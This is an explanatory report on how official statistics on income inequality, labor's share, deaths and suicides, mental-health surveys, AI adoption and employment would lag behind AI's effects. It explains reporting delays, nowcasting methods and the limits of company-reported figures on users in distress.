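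The timing of asset sales can also distort the trend, because an investor who sells after ten years of growth may appear to have earned the whole gain in one year. CBO found that income inequality fell in 2022 in large part because realized capital gains dropped from their record high in 2021.

Companies can also keep their profits instead of paying dividends. The owners get richer, but the retained profits do not normally appear on their tax returns or in their answers to income surveys. An AI company that put all its earnings into data centers could make its owners much wealthier without adding to their reported income.

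Surveys miss much of the pay at the top as well. Few very rich people take part, and those who do may leave out some of their income. To protect privacy, the monthly household survey's public files have also hidden exact pay above a limit. *Real-Time Inequality* (Blanchet, Saez and Zucman, 2023) puts that limit at $150,000 a year, roughly the 95th percentile, and notes that the top 5 percent earn about a quarter of all wages. Britain's series has long used tax records to correct the incomes of its richest respondents, but those records arrive late too, so statisticians have had to project them forward.

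Wealth statistics reflect rising share prices sooner. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* reported that the top 1 percent of US households held 31.7 percent of wealth in the third quarter of 2025. Kiowa County Press' *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* put the share at 31.9 percent by the end of that year.

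The totals behind these estimates are recent, but the information about who owns what is older. The Federal Reserve divides its quarterly totals among households using the Survey of Consumer Finances, which covers about 6,000 families. When it published the figures for late 2025, the latest available survey was from 2022. The Federal Reserve (2026) released the 2025 survey on October 9, 2026, and the next is due in 2028. A fortune made from AI in 2026 could not appear in new survey data until then.

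### How Realtime Inequality works

Blanchet, Saez and Zucman run a website, Realtime Inequality, that uses only public data to estimate how fast incomes are growing for different groups.

1. They start with the latest yearly file based on tax data. Each record represents a made-up adult, and together the records add up to all national income.
2. They match each record to a similar person in household surveys to add details that tax returns lack, such as education and race.
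3. They scale each type of income to its newest total in the national accounts. If total corporate profits rise by 25 percent, they raise everyone's share of those profits by 25 percent.
4. They update who has a job, using employment rates in the monthly household survey for groups defined by race, education, sex, age and marital status. Weekly benefit claims provide the number of people receiving unemployment insurance.
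5. They update the distribution of wages with the tax-based job count (QCEW), which gives average pay for about a million combinations of industry, county and public or private ownership. The monthly employer survey extends these figures to the present. For the lower 80 percent of earners, they give equal weight to the household survey. That weight then shrinks to zero at the 90th percentile.
6. They subtract taxes and add benefits, using eligibility rules to work out who receives money from a new program.

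For income from capital, step 3 amounts to

*y* = *s*₁*Y*₁ + *s*₂*Y*₂ + …

where *y* is a person's estimated capital income, *Y*₁ is the new national total for one type, such as corporate profits, and *s*₁ is the person's share of that type in the last tax-based file. The totals change every quarter, while the shares stay fixed until new tax data arrive.

Full results come out about two months after a quarter ends, or three for the fourth quarter, because BEA needs the extra time to estimate corporate profits. Some figures that depend little on profits, such as the bottom half's income, are ready within a month.

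### What the backtests found

To test the method, Blanchet and colleagues projected each yearly file from 1975 onward one year ahead and compared the result with the next actual file. This gave 44 predictions of income growth, the last for 2019.

| Group and type of income | Right about rise or fall | Typical error, percentage points | Usual variation in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
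| Bottom 50%, before taxes and benefits | 82% | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Middle 40%, before taxes and benefits | 82% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Next 9%, before taxes and benefits | 93% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Top 1%, before taxes and benefits | 89% | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Bottom 50%, after taxes and cash benefits | 70% | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. The last column is the standard deviation of actual growth. For income before taxes and benefits, the method was much more accurate than predicting average growth every year.

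For growth in the bottom half's income after taxes and cash benefits, the method's typical error was slightly larger than the usual variation, so always predicting the average would have worked about as well. In and just after recessions, the method understated this growth by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The economists suggest this was because their tests did not include new benefits Congress had created in past recessions. During the pandemic they modeled such payments directly. A government that wants to know whether aid is reaching poor households should trust this estimate less than the one for earnings.

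Tax data arrive almost two years late, so the economists also tested projections two years ahead. For income before taxes and benefits, the projections got the direction of change right 91 percent of the time for the bottom half and 93 percent for the top 1 percent. The tests appear to have used revised national accounts instead of the versions available at the time, which would make the results somewhat too favorable.

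Updating the data on jobs and wages made a large difference to the estimates in recessions. When the economists only scaled each type of income to its new total, they substantially overestimated income growth for the bottom half, because layoffs are spread unevenly across workers.

### How AI could break the method

Blanchet and colleagues assume that each group's share of each type of capital income stays the same from one tax-based file to the next. If the top 10 percent received 70 percent of corporate profits in one year, the method assigns them 70 percent the next year. Past data support this assumption. Around recessions, total profits have often fallen by 10 to 20 percent as a share of national income, while the top 10 percent's share of those profits has changed little from year to year.

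AI could change that by sending new profits to a different set of owners. Suppose corporate profits are $10 and the top 1 percent receive 40 percent of them, or $4. AI then moves $4 from wages to profits. The method assigns the top 1 percent 40 percent of the new $14 total, or $5.60. But if the extra profit goes to AI companies in which the top 1 percent own 80 percent of the shares, their true profit income is $4 + $3.20, or $7.20. The estimate misses half of their $3.20 gain and credits that $1.60 to people outside the top 1 percent.

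Tax returns would correct only part of this, because they do not show retained profits. Blanchet and colleagues note that profits of private companies tend to be more concentrated than those of listed ones, and they call for BEA to publish the two separately. Separate figures would help if the new winners were mostly private firms, but not if founders held unusually large stakes in listed AI companies.

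The method has a similar problem with wages. For the top 10 percent of earners, it depends on differences in average pay between industries and counties. If software firms in one county doubled the pay of their AI researchers and cut other salaries by the same total, average pay would not change, and the method would record no change at the top. After a 1986 law cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent, the method correctly predicted strong growth in top incomes in 1987 and 1988 but greatly underestimated it. The economists think executives' pay may have risen across firms within the same industries and counties.

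Some analysts make a simpler version of the same assumption. Equitable Growth's *Personal Income in the United States nudges up in May* applies BEA's 2024 distribution to current income totals to estimate how different households are faring. This is reasonable when income shares change slowly, but it cannot detect changes in those shares, which someone studying AI and inequality would want to find.

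### Labor's share

Labor's share of income is the fastest rough signal that income is moving from workers to owners. It can be calculated from national totals, without data on which households received the money.

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is all the income from production in the country, including wages, profits, interest, rent and taxes on production. The official figures are in BEA's Table 1.10, "Gross Domestic Income by Type of Income." The quarterly share is compensation of employees divided by the total. Table 1.11 gives the annual percentages.

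BEA revises both numbers a month after the first estimate and later replaces early wage figures with ones based on employers' tax filings. Each September it revises several years of estimates using more complete data, including business tax returns. An error in the job count can carry over into labor's share. If BEA cut its estimate of compensation by 0.5 percent, about the size of the March 2025 benchmark revision to jobs, labor's share would fall from 49.6 percent to about 49.5 percent. Returning the share to 50 percent would take a much larger revision, such as a 1.6 percent increase in compensation with no other changes.

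A real fall in labor's share could still have little to do with AI replacing workers. The share was falling for decades before ChatGPT. It can also drop when profits recover after a recession, or when higher tariffs add to taxes on production.

Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the value that equipment and buildings lose as they age. Computer chips lose value quickly, so building data centers raises depreciation. If compensation is $50 out of $100 and depreciation is $16, the official share is 50 percent, and compensation is 59.5 percent of the $84 left after depreciation. If compensation falls to $49.60 out of the same $100 and depreciation rises to $16.70, the official share drops to 49.6 percent, but the share after depreciation is still 59.5 percent. The share after depreciation is therefore also worth checking when someone suspects an AI effect.

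The official labor share can also mislead when people move from employment to self-employment, because it counts only employees' compensation. If a company dismisses an illustrator and hires her back as a freelancer for the same money, labor's share falls although her income has not. Blanchet and colleagues count 70 percent of self-employment income as labor income. They put labor at about 70 percent of national income, well above the official share, partly for this reason and partly because national income excludes depreciation.

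A fall in labor's share would be stronger evidence if it were concentrated in industries that had adopted AI heavily, especially if similar industries that had adopted less showed no such fall. But AI can cause harm without changing labor's share, as when a company dismisses ten clerks and spends all their wages on one AI engineer.

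## When death and mental-health figures arrive

AI could also harm people's health by putting them out of work, and chatbots might comfort lonely users or make distressed ones feel worse. The US count of all deaths is nearly complete within two months, but counts of suicides and drug overdoses take much longer. Some mental-health surveys release results twice a year, while England repeats one study only every seven to nine years.

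### From a death certificate to the national count

Suppose two people die in the same American town on Monday, March 2, 2026, one of a heart attack and the other of a suspected overdose. A doctor certifies the first death and describes the cause in ordinary words. The state's vital records office registers the certificate and sends an electronic record to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). NCHS converts the description into a standard international code and sends a coded copy back to the state. Most records reach NCHS within one or two weeks of the death, according to Vaughn's *From Numbers to Knowledge* (2024).

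A suspected overdose goes to a coroner or medical examiner, an official who investigates sudden and unnatural deaths. Investigators may examine the scene, question relatives, order an autopsy and send samples to a toxicology laboratory. Vaughn puts the wait for a cause of death in such cases at three to six months. Suicides often need some of the same steps.

A coroner may file a certificate that gives the manner of death as "pending investigation." The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) can then count the death in the total, but not yet as an overdose. Coding adds further delay. *Enhancing timeliness of drug overdose mortality surveillance* (Ward, Rock and colleagues, 2019) reports that NCHS staff coded about two-thirds of overdose deaths by hand, compared with one-fifth of all deaths.

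The codes for suicide record the method but not the reason. Even an instant count would not show whether the people who died had lost jobs to AI or confided in chatbots.

### Completeness after three, six and nine months

*Completeness* is the share of a period's records that have arrived by a given date. NCHS saves a copy of its death database every week, so it can later compare each copy with the final count. *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death* (Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen, 2025) makes this comparison for the 3.1 million US deaths in 2023.

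| Cause of death | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 39 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19 | 84.8% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Suicide | 33.4% | 89.1% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Homicide | 21.6% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Drug overdose | 3.0% | 57.4% | 89.5% | 96.7% |

An incomplete count can hide a rise in deaths. Suppose 4,000 people die by suicide in a normal month, and the number rises by 10 percent to 4,400. If records arrived as they did in 2023, NCHS would have 3,414 of them after eight weeks, which would look like a 15 percent fall. After 13 weeks it would have 3,920, still fewer than normal. The count would pass 4,000 in week 15. If overdose deaths rose by 10 percent, their count would not pass its normal level until week 28. Analysts can correct for missing records, but only by assuming that records arrive at a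 predictable pace.

The delay also varies by state. Sixteen weeks after death, NCHS had 98 percent of Kentucky's overdose records but only 8.5 percent of Oklahoma's, although it had more than 99 percent of all death records from both states. If Congress sent emergency money to states as soon as their overdose counts rose, Oklahoma could wait months longer than Kentucky for help with the same problem.

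Women's suicides in 2017 took longer to appear in the death figures than men's. Ahmad, Dokpesi and colleagues (2020), in *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Sex, Age, and Geography*, found that the 13-week figures included 90.1 percent of men's suicides and 84.4 percent of women's. This may be because more of the women's deaths needed toxicology tests. An early count could therefore understate a rise in suicides that mainly affected women.

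### Ten years of faster reporting

Older articles often give completeness figures much lower than recent ones. NCHS's first timeliness report, on deaths in 2015, found that 83.9 percent of all records were available by 13 weeks, but only 37.8 percent of overdose records. Hochstatter, Rastogi and colleagues still cited the overdose figure in 2022, in *Predicting accidental drug overdose as the cause of fatality in near real-time*. For deaths in 2023, 99.0 percent of all records were available by 13 weeks, but only 57.4 percent of overdose records.

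Measured in roughly the same way, overdose reporting improved a little between 2017 and 2023. Ahmad and colleagues found 70.0 percent of overdose records available at 13 weeks for 2017, compared with 57.4 percent for 2023 in the newer study, but the two studies counted the weeks differently. Ahmad and colleagues counted from the end of each quarter, when a death early in the quarter was already almost three months old. The newer study counts from the week of death. Averaging its figures for weeks 13 to 25 roughly reproduces the older method and gives about 76 percent for 2023.

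### Weekly counts, final data and full reports

NCHS publishes death figures in several stages. The table gives a recent example of each stage, with the actual release date where known and otherwise the date listed in CDC's *2026 Schedule of NCHS Statistical Products and Reports*.

| Release | Example | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly provisional counts | Deaths through the previous week | About 1 week, but very incomplete |
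| Monthly overdose counts | 12 months to December 2025, on May 13, 2026 | 4½ months |
| Provisional report on the year | 2025, in July 2026 | 6 months |
| Quarterly rates by cause | July to September 2025, on June 23, 2026 | Almost 9 months |
| First final data | 2024, on January 29, 2026 | 13 months |
| Final report on leading causes | 2024, on September 22, 2026 | Almost 21 months |
| Full final report | 2023, on November 12, 2026 | 34 months |

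The monthly overdose release is slow to show a change because each figure covers twelve months. If overdose deaths jumped by 20 percent in December, the total for the year to December would rise by less than 2 percent.

Final death data usually come out about 11 months after the year ends. NCHS released its first final figures for 2023 on December 19, 2024, according to CDC's *New Reports Confirm U.S. Life Expectancy Increased While Drug Overdose Deaths Decreased* (2024). The 2024 figures took about a month longer, perhaps because of the government shutdown in autumn 2025. NCHS plans to release the first final figures for 2025 in December 2026.

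CDC's *National Vital Statistics System* lists the full report on 2023 deaths under November 12, 2026, almost two years after the first final figures. A government watching for a rise in deaths can use the earlier figures, but researchers who need the detailed tables must wait for the full report.

A full year's provisional death total is usually very close to the final one. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2025), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 3,072,039 deaths in 2024 from records received by June 1, 2025, and the final count was 627 higher.

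Small changes in a single cause of death are less certain. The next edition of *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reported 48,789 suicides in 2025, 35 fewer than in 2024. It used records received by May 10, about 19 weeks after the last week of December. In 2023, NCHS was still missing about 5 percent of suicide records 19 weeks after the deaths. The same share of one week's suicides would be about 45 deaths, enough to turn the fall into a rise. The provisional figures show that suicides changed little in 2025, but not whether they rose or fell.

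### Inquests in England and Wales

In England and Wales, every possible suicide goes to a coroner, and a registrar cannot register the death until the coroner completes an inquest. The main statistics count suicides by year of registration. ONS (2026) reports a median delay of 184 days for suicides registered in England between July and September 2026, down from 190 days a year earlier.

Most of the suicides registered in England in the first nine months of 2026 happened before that year. Of the 4,132 registered, 1,345 (32.6 percent) happened in 2026, 2,276 in 2025, and 511 in 2024 or earlier.

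If someone died by suicide on January 1, 2026, and the inquest took the median time, a registrar would have recorded the death on July 4. It would then belong in the third-quarter figures, which ONS published on November 27, 330 days after the death. Inquests vary in length, so a sudden rise in suicides in January would be spread over several quarters of registrations. Registrations could also rise without any more deaths if coroners worked through a backlog.

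*How suicide statistics are changing* (ONS, 2025) explains that the ONS now gives both the date of death and the date of registration to help people interpret the figures. The fact-checking organization Full Fact had warned that readers could misunderstand the statistics without more explanation.

A change in the standard of proof for suicide also complicates comparisons with earlier years. In July 2018, the standard dropped from "beyond all reasonable doubt" to "on the balance of probabilities" (ONS, 2025), so coroners can classify more deaths as suicides even if the number of people who take their own lives stays the same.

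### Counting suspected deaths before they are confirmed

England has a faster series, published without waiting for inquests. Local police report suspected suicides, and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) publishes monthly rates by date of death, age group and sex. The figures for April 2026 came out on July 30 (*Near to real-time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England*, 2026). Coroners have not confirmed these deaths as suicides, and some police records are missing, so OHID warns against using the series to count suicides. It is better suited to detecting changes in the pattern.

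In January 2025, OHID moved this series from monthly to quarterly publication after research with users, according to its *Near to real-time suspected suicide surveillance for England*. A suspected suicide on February 1, 2026 would first appear in the July 30 release, almost six months later. With monthly publication and the same three-month lag, it would have appeared about two months sooner.

New York City's medical examiner has a much faster method for identifying accidental overdoses. Within 72 hours of a death, staff use evidence from the scene and the person's history to rate how likely it is that an overdose was the cause. Officials do not have to wait for toxicology results, but they have to accept some errors. Hochstatter and colleagues found that the method caught 77 percent of accidental overdose deaths in 2018, and that 21 percent of the cases it flagged had another cause or an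 undetermined one.

By 2020, the method was catching only 66 percent, probably because the office took in fewer bodies for examination during the pandemic. Between 2018 and 2020, flagged cases rose by 25 percent while confirmed accidental overdoses rose by 57 percent, so the early count showed less than half of the increase.

Software can also read the wording on death certificates before NCHS codes it. Ward and colleagues trained a program on Kentucky certificates from 2017 and tested it on those from 2018. It found 891 of 912 overdose deaths and wrongly flagged 35 others. This avoids the coding delay, but the program can't identify an overdose until the coroner writes down a cause.

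French researchers used a similar method to track suicides during the pandemic. According to *Reactive surveillance of suicides during the COVID-19 pandemic in France*, electronic death certificates can supply causes of death within 24 to 48 hours. Only about 34 percent of French death certificates were electronic in March 2022, up from 20 percent two years earlier.

### Surveys of mental health

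Most people with depression or anxiety never attempt suicide, so death records miss most changes in mental health. Surveys can detect milder problems, and they include people who have not sought treatment.

| Survey | How often | Recent results | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Interview Survey, early estimates | Twice a year | 2025, in May 2026 | 5 months |
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | Yearly | 2024, in July 2025 | 7 months |
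| Youth Risk Behavior Survey | Every two years | 2023, in August 2024 | More than a year |
| England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey | Every seven to nine years | 2023–24, from June 2025 | 11 months after interviews ended |

The National Health Interview Survey is the quickest of these. NCHS scheduled its first-half 2025 estimates for release on January 30, 2026, and its full-year estimates for May 28. More detailed analysis takes longer. A report on adults' mental-health treatment in 2024 was due on June 25, 2026, almost 18 months after that year ended.

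The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks people aged 12 and over about drug use, mental illness and suicidal thoughts. Many answers cover the twelve months before the interview, so the 2024 results partly describe 2023. In April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services laid off the team that ran the survey, but the 2024 results still came out that July.

In June 2026, CDC researchers published a study of suspected suicide attempts that still used the 2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey for its figure on attempts reported by high school students themselves. Students answered that survey within months of ChatGPT's release, so it provides little evidence about the effects of chatbots that teenagers began using later.

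In April 2020, the Census Bureau launched a much faster national survey, the online Household Pulse Survey, which asked about symptoms of anxiety and depression and produced results within weeks. Usually fewer than one in ten invited households took part, so those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. The bureau ended the survey in 2024 and replaced it in January 2025 with the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, which uses a standing panel of households and runs less often. NCHS also runs the Rapid Surveys System and scheduled the results of its seventh round for February 2026.

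England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey is slow but unusually thorough. Its interviewers ask detailed diagnostic questions that can identify people with undiagnosed disorders. The survey took place in 1993, 2000, 2007, 2014 and 2023–24. Any change between the last two surveys could have happened before the pandemic, during it or in the first months of widespread chatbot use.

Data on people already receiving care can be just as old. Britain's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH) studies suicides among mental-health patients. Its *Annual report 2026* covers 2013 to 2023.

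### Emergency departments as a quicker source

CDC's National Syndromic Surveillance Program collects records from about 83 percent of US emergency departments, usually within 24 hours of a visit. The records have no names, and software searches the diagnoses and notes for signs of a suicide attempt.

*Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues (June 2026), used this system to study 2021 to 2025. New hospitals joining the program could have raised the number of recorded attempts even if actual attempts had not increased, so the researchers kept only the 3,184 facilities, out of 5,398, that had reported consistently throughout. Those facilities supplied about 81 percent of the recorded visits. The researchers found 833,335 visits for suspected suicide attempts among 527 million visits for any reason.

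The main measure, suspected attempts per 10,000 emergency visits, fell by 7 percent, from 16.6 in 2021 to 15.5 in 2025. But the average monthly number of suspected attempts rose slightly, from 13,668 to 13,889. The rate fell because total emergency visits grew by 9 percent, after a period when the pandemic may have kept people away from hospitals.

| Age group | Monthly suspected attempts, 2021 | Monthly suspected attempts, 2025 | Change in number | Change per 10,000 visits |
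|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 13,668 | 13,889 | +2% | −7% |
| 12–17 | 3,800 | 3,295 | −13% | −21% |
| 55–64 | 852 | 1,021 | +20% | +15% |
| 65 and over | 572 | 803 | +40% | +12% |

Adolescents had the highest rate of suspected suicide attempts throughout the period, but both the rate and the number of suspected attempts fell. That is better evidence of an improvement than a fall in the rate alone. It also doesn't fit the claim that chatbots caused a large rise in suicide attempts among teenagers, although the overall decline could have hidden harm to some of them.

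Between 2024 and 2025, by contrast, the adolescent rate rose about 8 percent, from 73.3 to 78.9 per 10,000 visits. The number of suspected attempts rose by only 2 percent, while adolescents' visits for all reasons fell by 5 percent. A trigger based on the rate would have responded mainly to fewer teenagers coming in with other problems. An official should check the number and the rate together, and compare both with the size of the local population where possible. Singichetti and colleagues could not make the population comparison because they did not know how many people each emergency department served.

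Emergency records also miss most suicide attempts. In the 2023 youth survey, 9 percent of high school students reported an attempt in the previous year, but only 2 percent reported one that needed treatment by a doctor or nurse. If people became less willing to go to hospital, recorded attempts could fall while actual attempts rose.

CDC had most of the study's records within a day, but the analysis came out more than five months after the last visits it covered and more than five years after the first. Health officials with direct access to the records don't have to wait for such a study. In North Carolina, authorized state and local officials can see emergency visits in "near real time," according to *Understanding Overdose Data*, a guide from the state health department. A legislator who relies on published research may see the same trend half a year later.

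### What AI companies report about users in distress

AI companies can see some signs of distress before any hospital or statistical agency does. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07 percent, and the share showing signs of possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15 percent.

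OpenAI had announced that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. At that scale, the percentages amount to roughly 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called its figures initial estimates and cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

At such low rates, even a very accurate detector can be badly wrong about the total. Suppose 0.10 percent of users have suicidal intentions, and the detector finds all of them but also flags 0.05 percent of everyone else. It would report about 0.15 percent, and about a third of the people it flagged would have been flagged wrongly. A small change to the detector could look like a large change in users' mental health.

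Other companies' figures may measure something different. Anthropic reported in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) that 2.9 percent of conversations with its Claude chatbot involved emotional support, advice or companionship. That is a share of conversations, not people, and it includes users with ordinary problems. Comparing it with OpenAI's 0.15 percent would not show which product had more users in distress or which was safer.

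These counts cannot show whether a chatbot caused harm, because they do not show what would have happened to the same people without it. Someone who already feels suicidal may turn to ChatGPT for help. CDC reports that an estimated 2.9 million people aged 12 and over in the United States attempted suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk. If the number of users doubled and the percentage in distress stayed the same, the count would double even if the product had harmed no one.

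Harm can also occur while the count stays steady. Suppose 1,000 distressed users talk to a chatbot, which helps 50 of them and makes 30 worse. The company would record 1,000 distressed users, just as it would if the chatbot had affected no one. To detect the harm, researchers would have to follow the users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or who used a different version.

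Randomly assigning people to groups can make that comparison more reliable. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier at the end. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so heavy use may have increased loneliness, or lonely people may have used it more.

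## How fast AI could change jobs, incomes and health

The faster AI changes jobs, incomes and health, the more a reporting delay of two months or two years matters. Estimates of that speed vary widely, partly because people measure different things. AI may be able to do a job long before many employers use it for that job, and employers may use AI for years without cutting staff. These speeds can be compared using the *doubling time*, which is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large.

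| What is growing | Latest figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete | About a work week, November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Yearly rate of sales at the two leading AI companies | Over $100 billion, August 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Share of US businesses using AI | 25 percent, November 1, 2026 | About 21 months |
| AI's effect on total US employment | No agreed figure | Unknown |

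### What AI can do

The best-known measure of AI capability is the *50% time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The model's horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that models usually finish much faster than people.

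In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. It released an update with longer tasks on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time is 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A 40-hour week is more than 17 times as long, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

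The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. A model rated at 40 hours might then have a true horizon of 17 hours or 92 hours.

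A one-week horizon on METR's scale doesn't mean that AI can do a week of someone's job. Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human testers know no more about the project than a new hire would. Much office work depends on knowing the customers and colleagues, and can't be scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI and Google data on AI's work inside those companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

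METR found a similar weakness when it tested models' judgment by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models as borderline on this work, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such abilities are also "getting harder to measure." Officials who want early warning from capability tests can expect the tests to become less precise as AI improves.

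### How many businesses use AI, and how much they spend

Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The results come out about 18 days after the period they cover, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates them. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. At that rate the share doubles about every 21 months, and two more doublings would include nearly every business.

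A change in wording makes the series harder to compare over time. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent of businesses said yes. It then asked about using AI in any business function, and measured use jumped to about 18 percent, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. Readers unaware of the change could mistake this jump for AI use almost doubling in weeks.

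*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey in October 2026 to comply with a presidential executive order. The national figure changed little, falling to 24.2 percent and then rising to 25.0 percent. The figure for health care and social assistance fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent. The new wording may have confused some respondents, but figures for single industries often move by two or three points between surveys.

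Short-term changes can be misleading even when the survey question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that seemed to show AI use slowing at large companies, but use grew quickly in the following year. Willison found that, under the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October.

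Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whom researchers count and how. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI by September 2026. That figure comes from payments data from Ramp, a company-card provider whose customers are not a random sample of employers.

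A business counts as an AI user whether one employee occasionally drafts an email with it or a whole department depends on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week.

Spending is a better guide to how heavily customers use AI. Customers pay AI companies for *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In August 2026 Warsh cited reports that token sales at the two leading AI companies were running at more than $100 billion a year, up more than 500 percent from a year earlier. At 500 percent a year, sales double about every 4.6 months. The number of US businesses using AI grew by only about 40 percent over a similar period, so much of the growth in sales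 probably came from existing customers buying more. A few software companies could account for a large part of that growth, in which case it would be a poor measure of how quickly AI use is growing in the typical office.

Money can reach the owners of AI companies well before AI changes many jobs. Warsh also noted that profits at the large companies in the S&P 500 had grown by more than 20 percent in a year, but he didn't say how much of that was due to AI. Labor's share of income has also fallen, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

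### What has happened to jobs

Researchers have found little effect on total employment so far. The evidence of harm mostly concerns young people entering office work.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, compared changes in the mix of US occupations since ChatGPT's release with changes during earlier waves of technology. Its index adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment, whether a rise or a fall, and halves the total. If clerks fell from 2 to 1 percent of workers, nurses rose from 3 to 4 percent, and other occupations' shares stayed the same, the index would be 1 percentage point.

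Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had begun before AI became widespread. Occupations more exposed to AI showed no unusual change in employment or unemployment. TechRepublic's *Study: ChatGPT Hasn't Upended the US Job Market…Yet* quotes the lab's conclusion that there had been no "discernible disruption" in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release.

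The index could reveal a mass movement of workers out of exposed occupations but not a small loss, because removing 160,000 clerical jobs from the economy would change it by only about 0.1 points. It would also miss a change within an occupation, such as firms keeping their experienced bookkeepers but no longer hiring young ones.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, first published in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on earnings or hours. But the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks on their own. The study also compared people who already had jobs, so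 it provides little evidence about people whom employers never hired.

Most employers report that AI has not affected employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent said it had raised employment, 2.0 percent said it had lowered it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers were similar two years earlier. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

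As noted earlier, such answers can miss losses caused by a competitor's use of AI. They also count firms instead of jobs, so they can show as many firms gaining staff as losing it even when total jobs fall because the losses are bigger.

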